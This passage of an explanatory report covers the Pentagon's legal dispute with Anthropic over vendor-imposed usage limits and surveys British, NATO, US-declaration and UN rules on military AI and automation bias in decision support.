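The second designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic's products from its systems and contracts. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

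For now, a vendor that insists on its own limits risks losing the Pentagon's business. The government holds that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military uses a tool, and a commander does need to know that the tool will work when he needs it. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials reply that the ruling will discourage companies from adopting safeguards. A model can be too unreliable for a lawful use, and if vendors may not rule out such uses, the Pentagon has to find them through its own testing.

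### Allies and international promises

Britain comes closer to a general rule on AI used for advice. Joint Service Publication 936, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, gives its staff mandatory direction on all AI, including tools unconnected to weapons. Senior officers in each part of the ministry are responsible for ensuring that teams assess the risks and test their systems. But the publication is internal policy, which the ministry can change without a vote in Parliament.

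NATO's members agreed in 2021 on six principles for military AI, including accountability, traceability and reliability. These are political commitments that each member applies through its own rules. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, so officers from different countries may use the same software under different national policies.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls on states to train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand the systems' limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The State Department has described it as covering decision-support systems as well as weapons. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding and has no inspectors or penalties.

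The UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva have produced no binding rule on automation bias either. Their 11 guiding principles of 2019 keep humans responsible for decisions to use weapons but do not mention the bias. The United States and several allies later proposed measures to reduce automation bias among operators, and working drafts have included similar language. The talks cover only autonomous weapons, so even a treaty based on those drafts might not apply to a chatbot that recommends a target to an officer.
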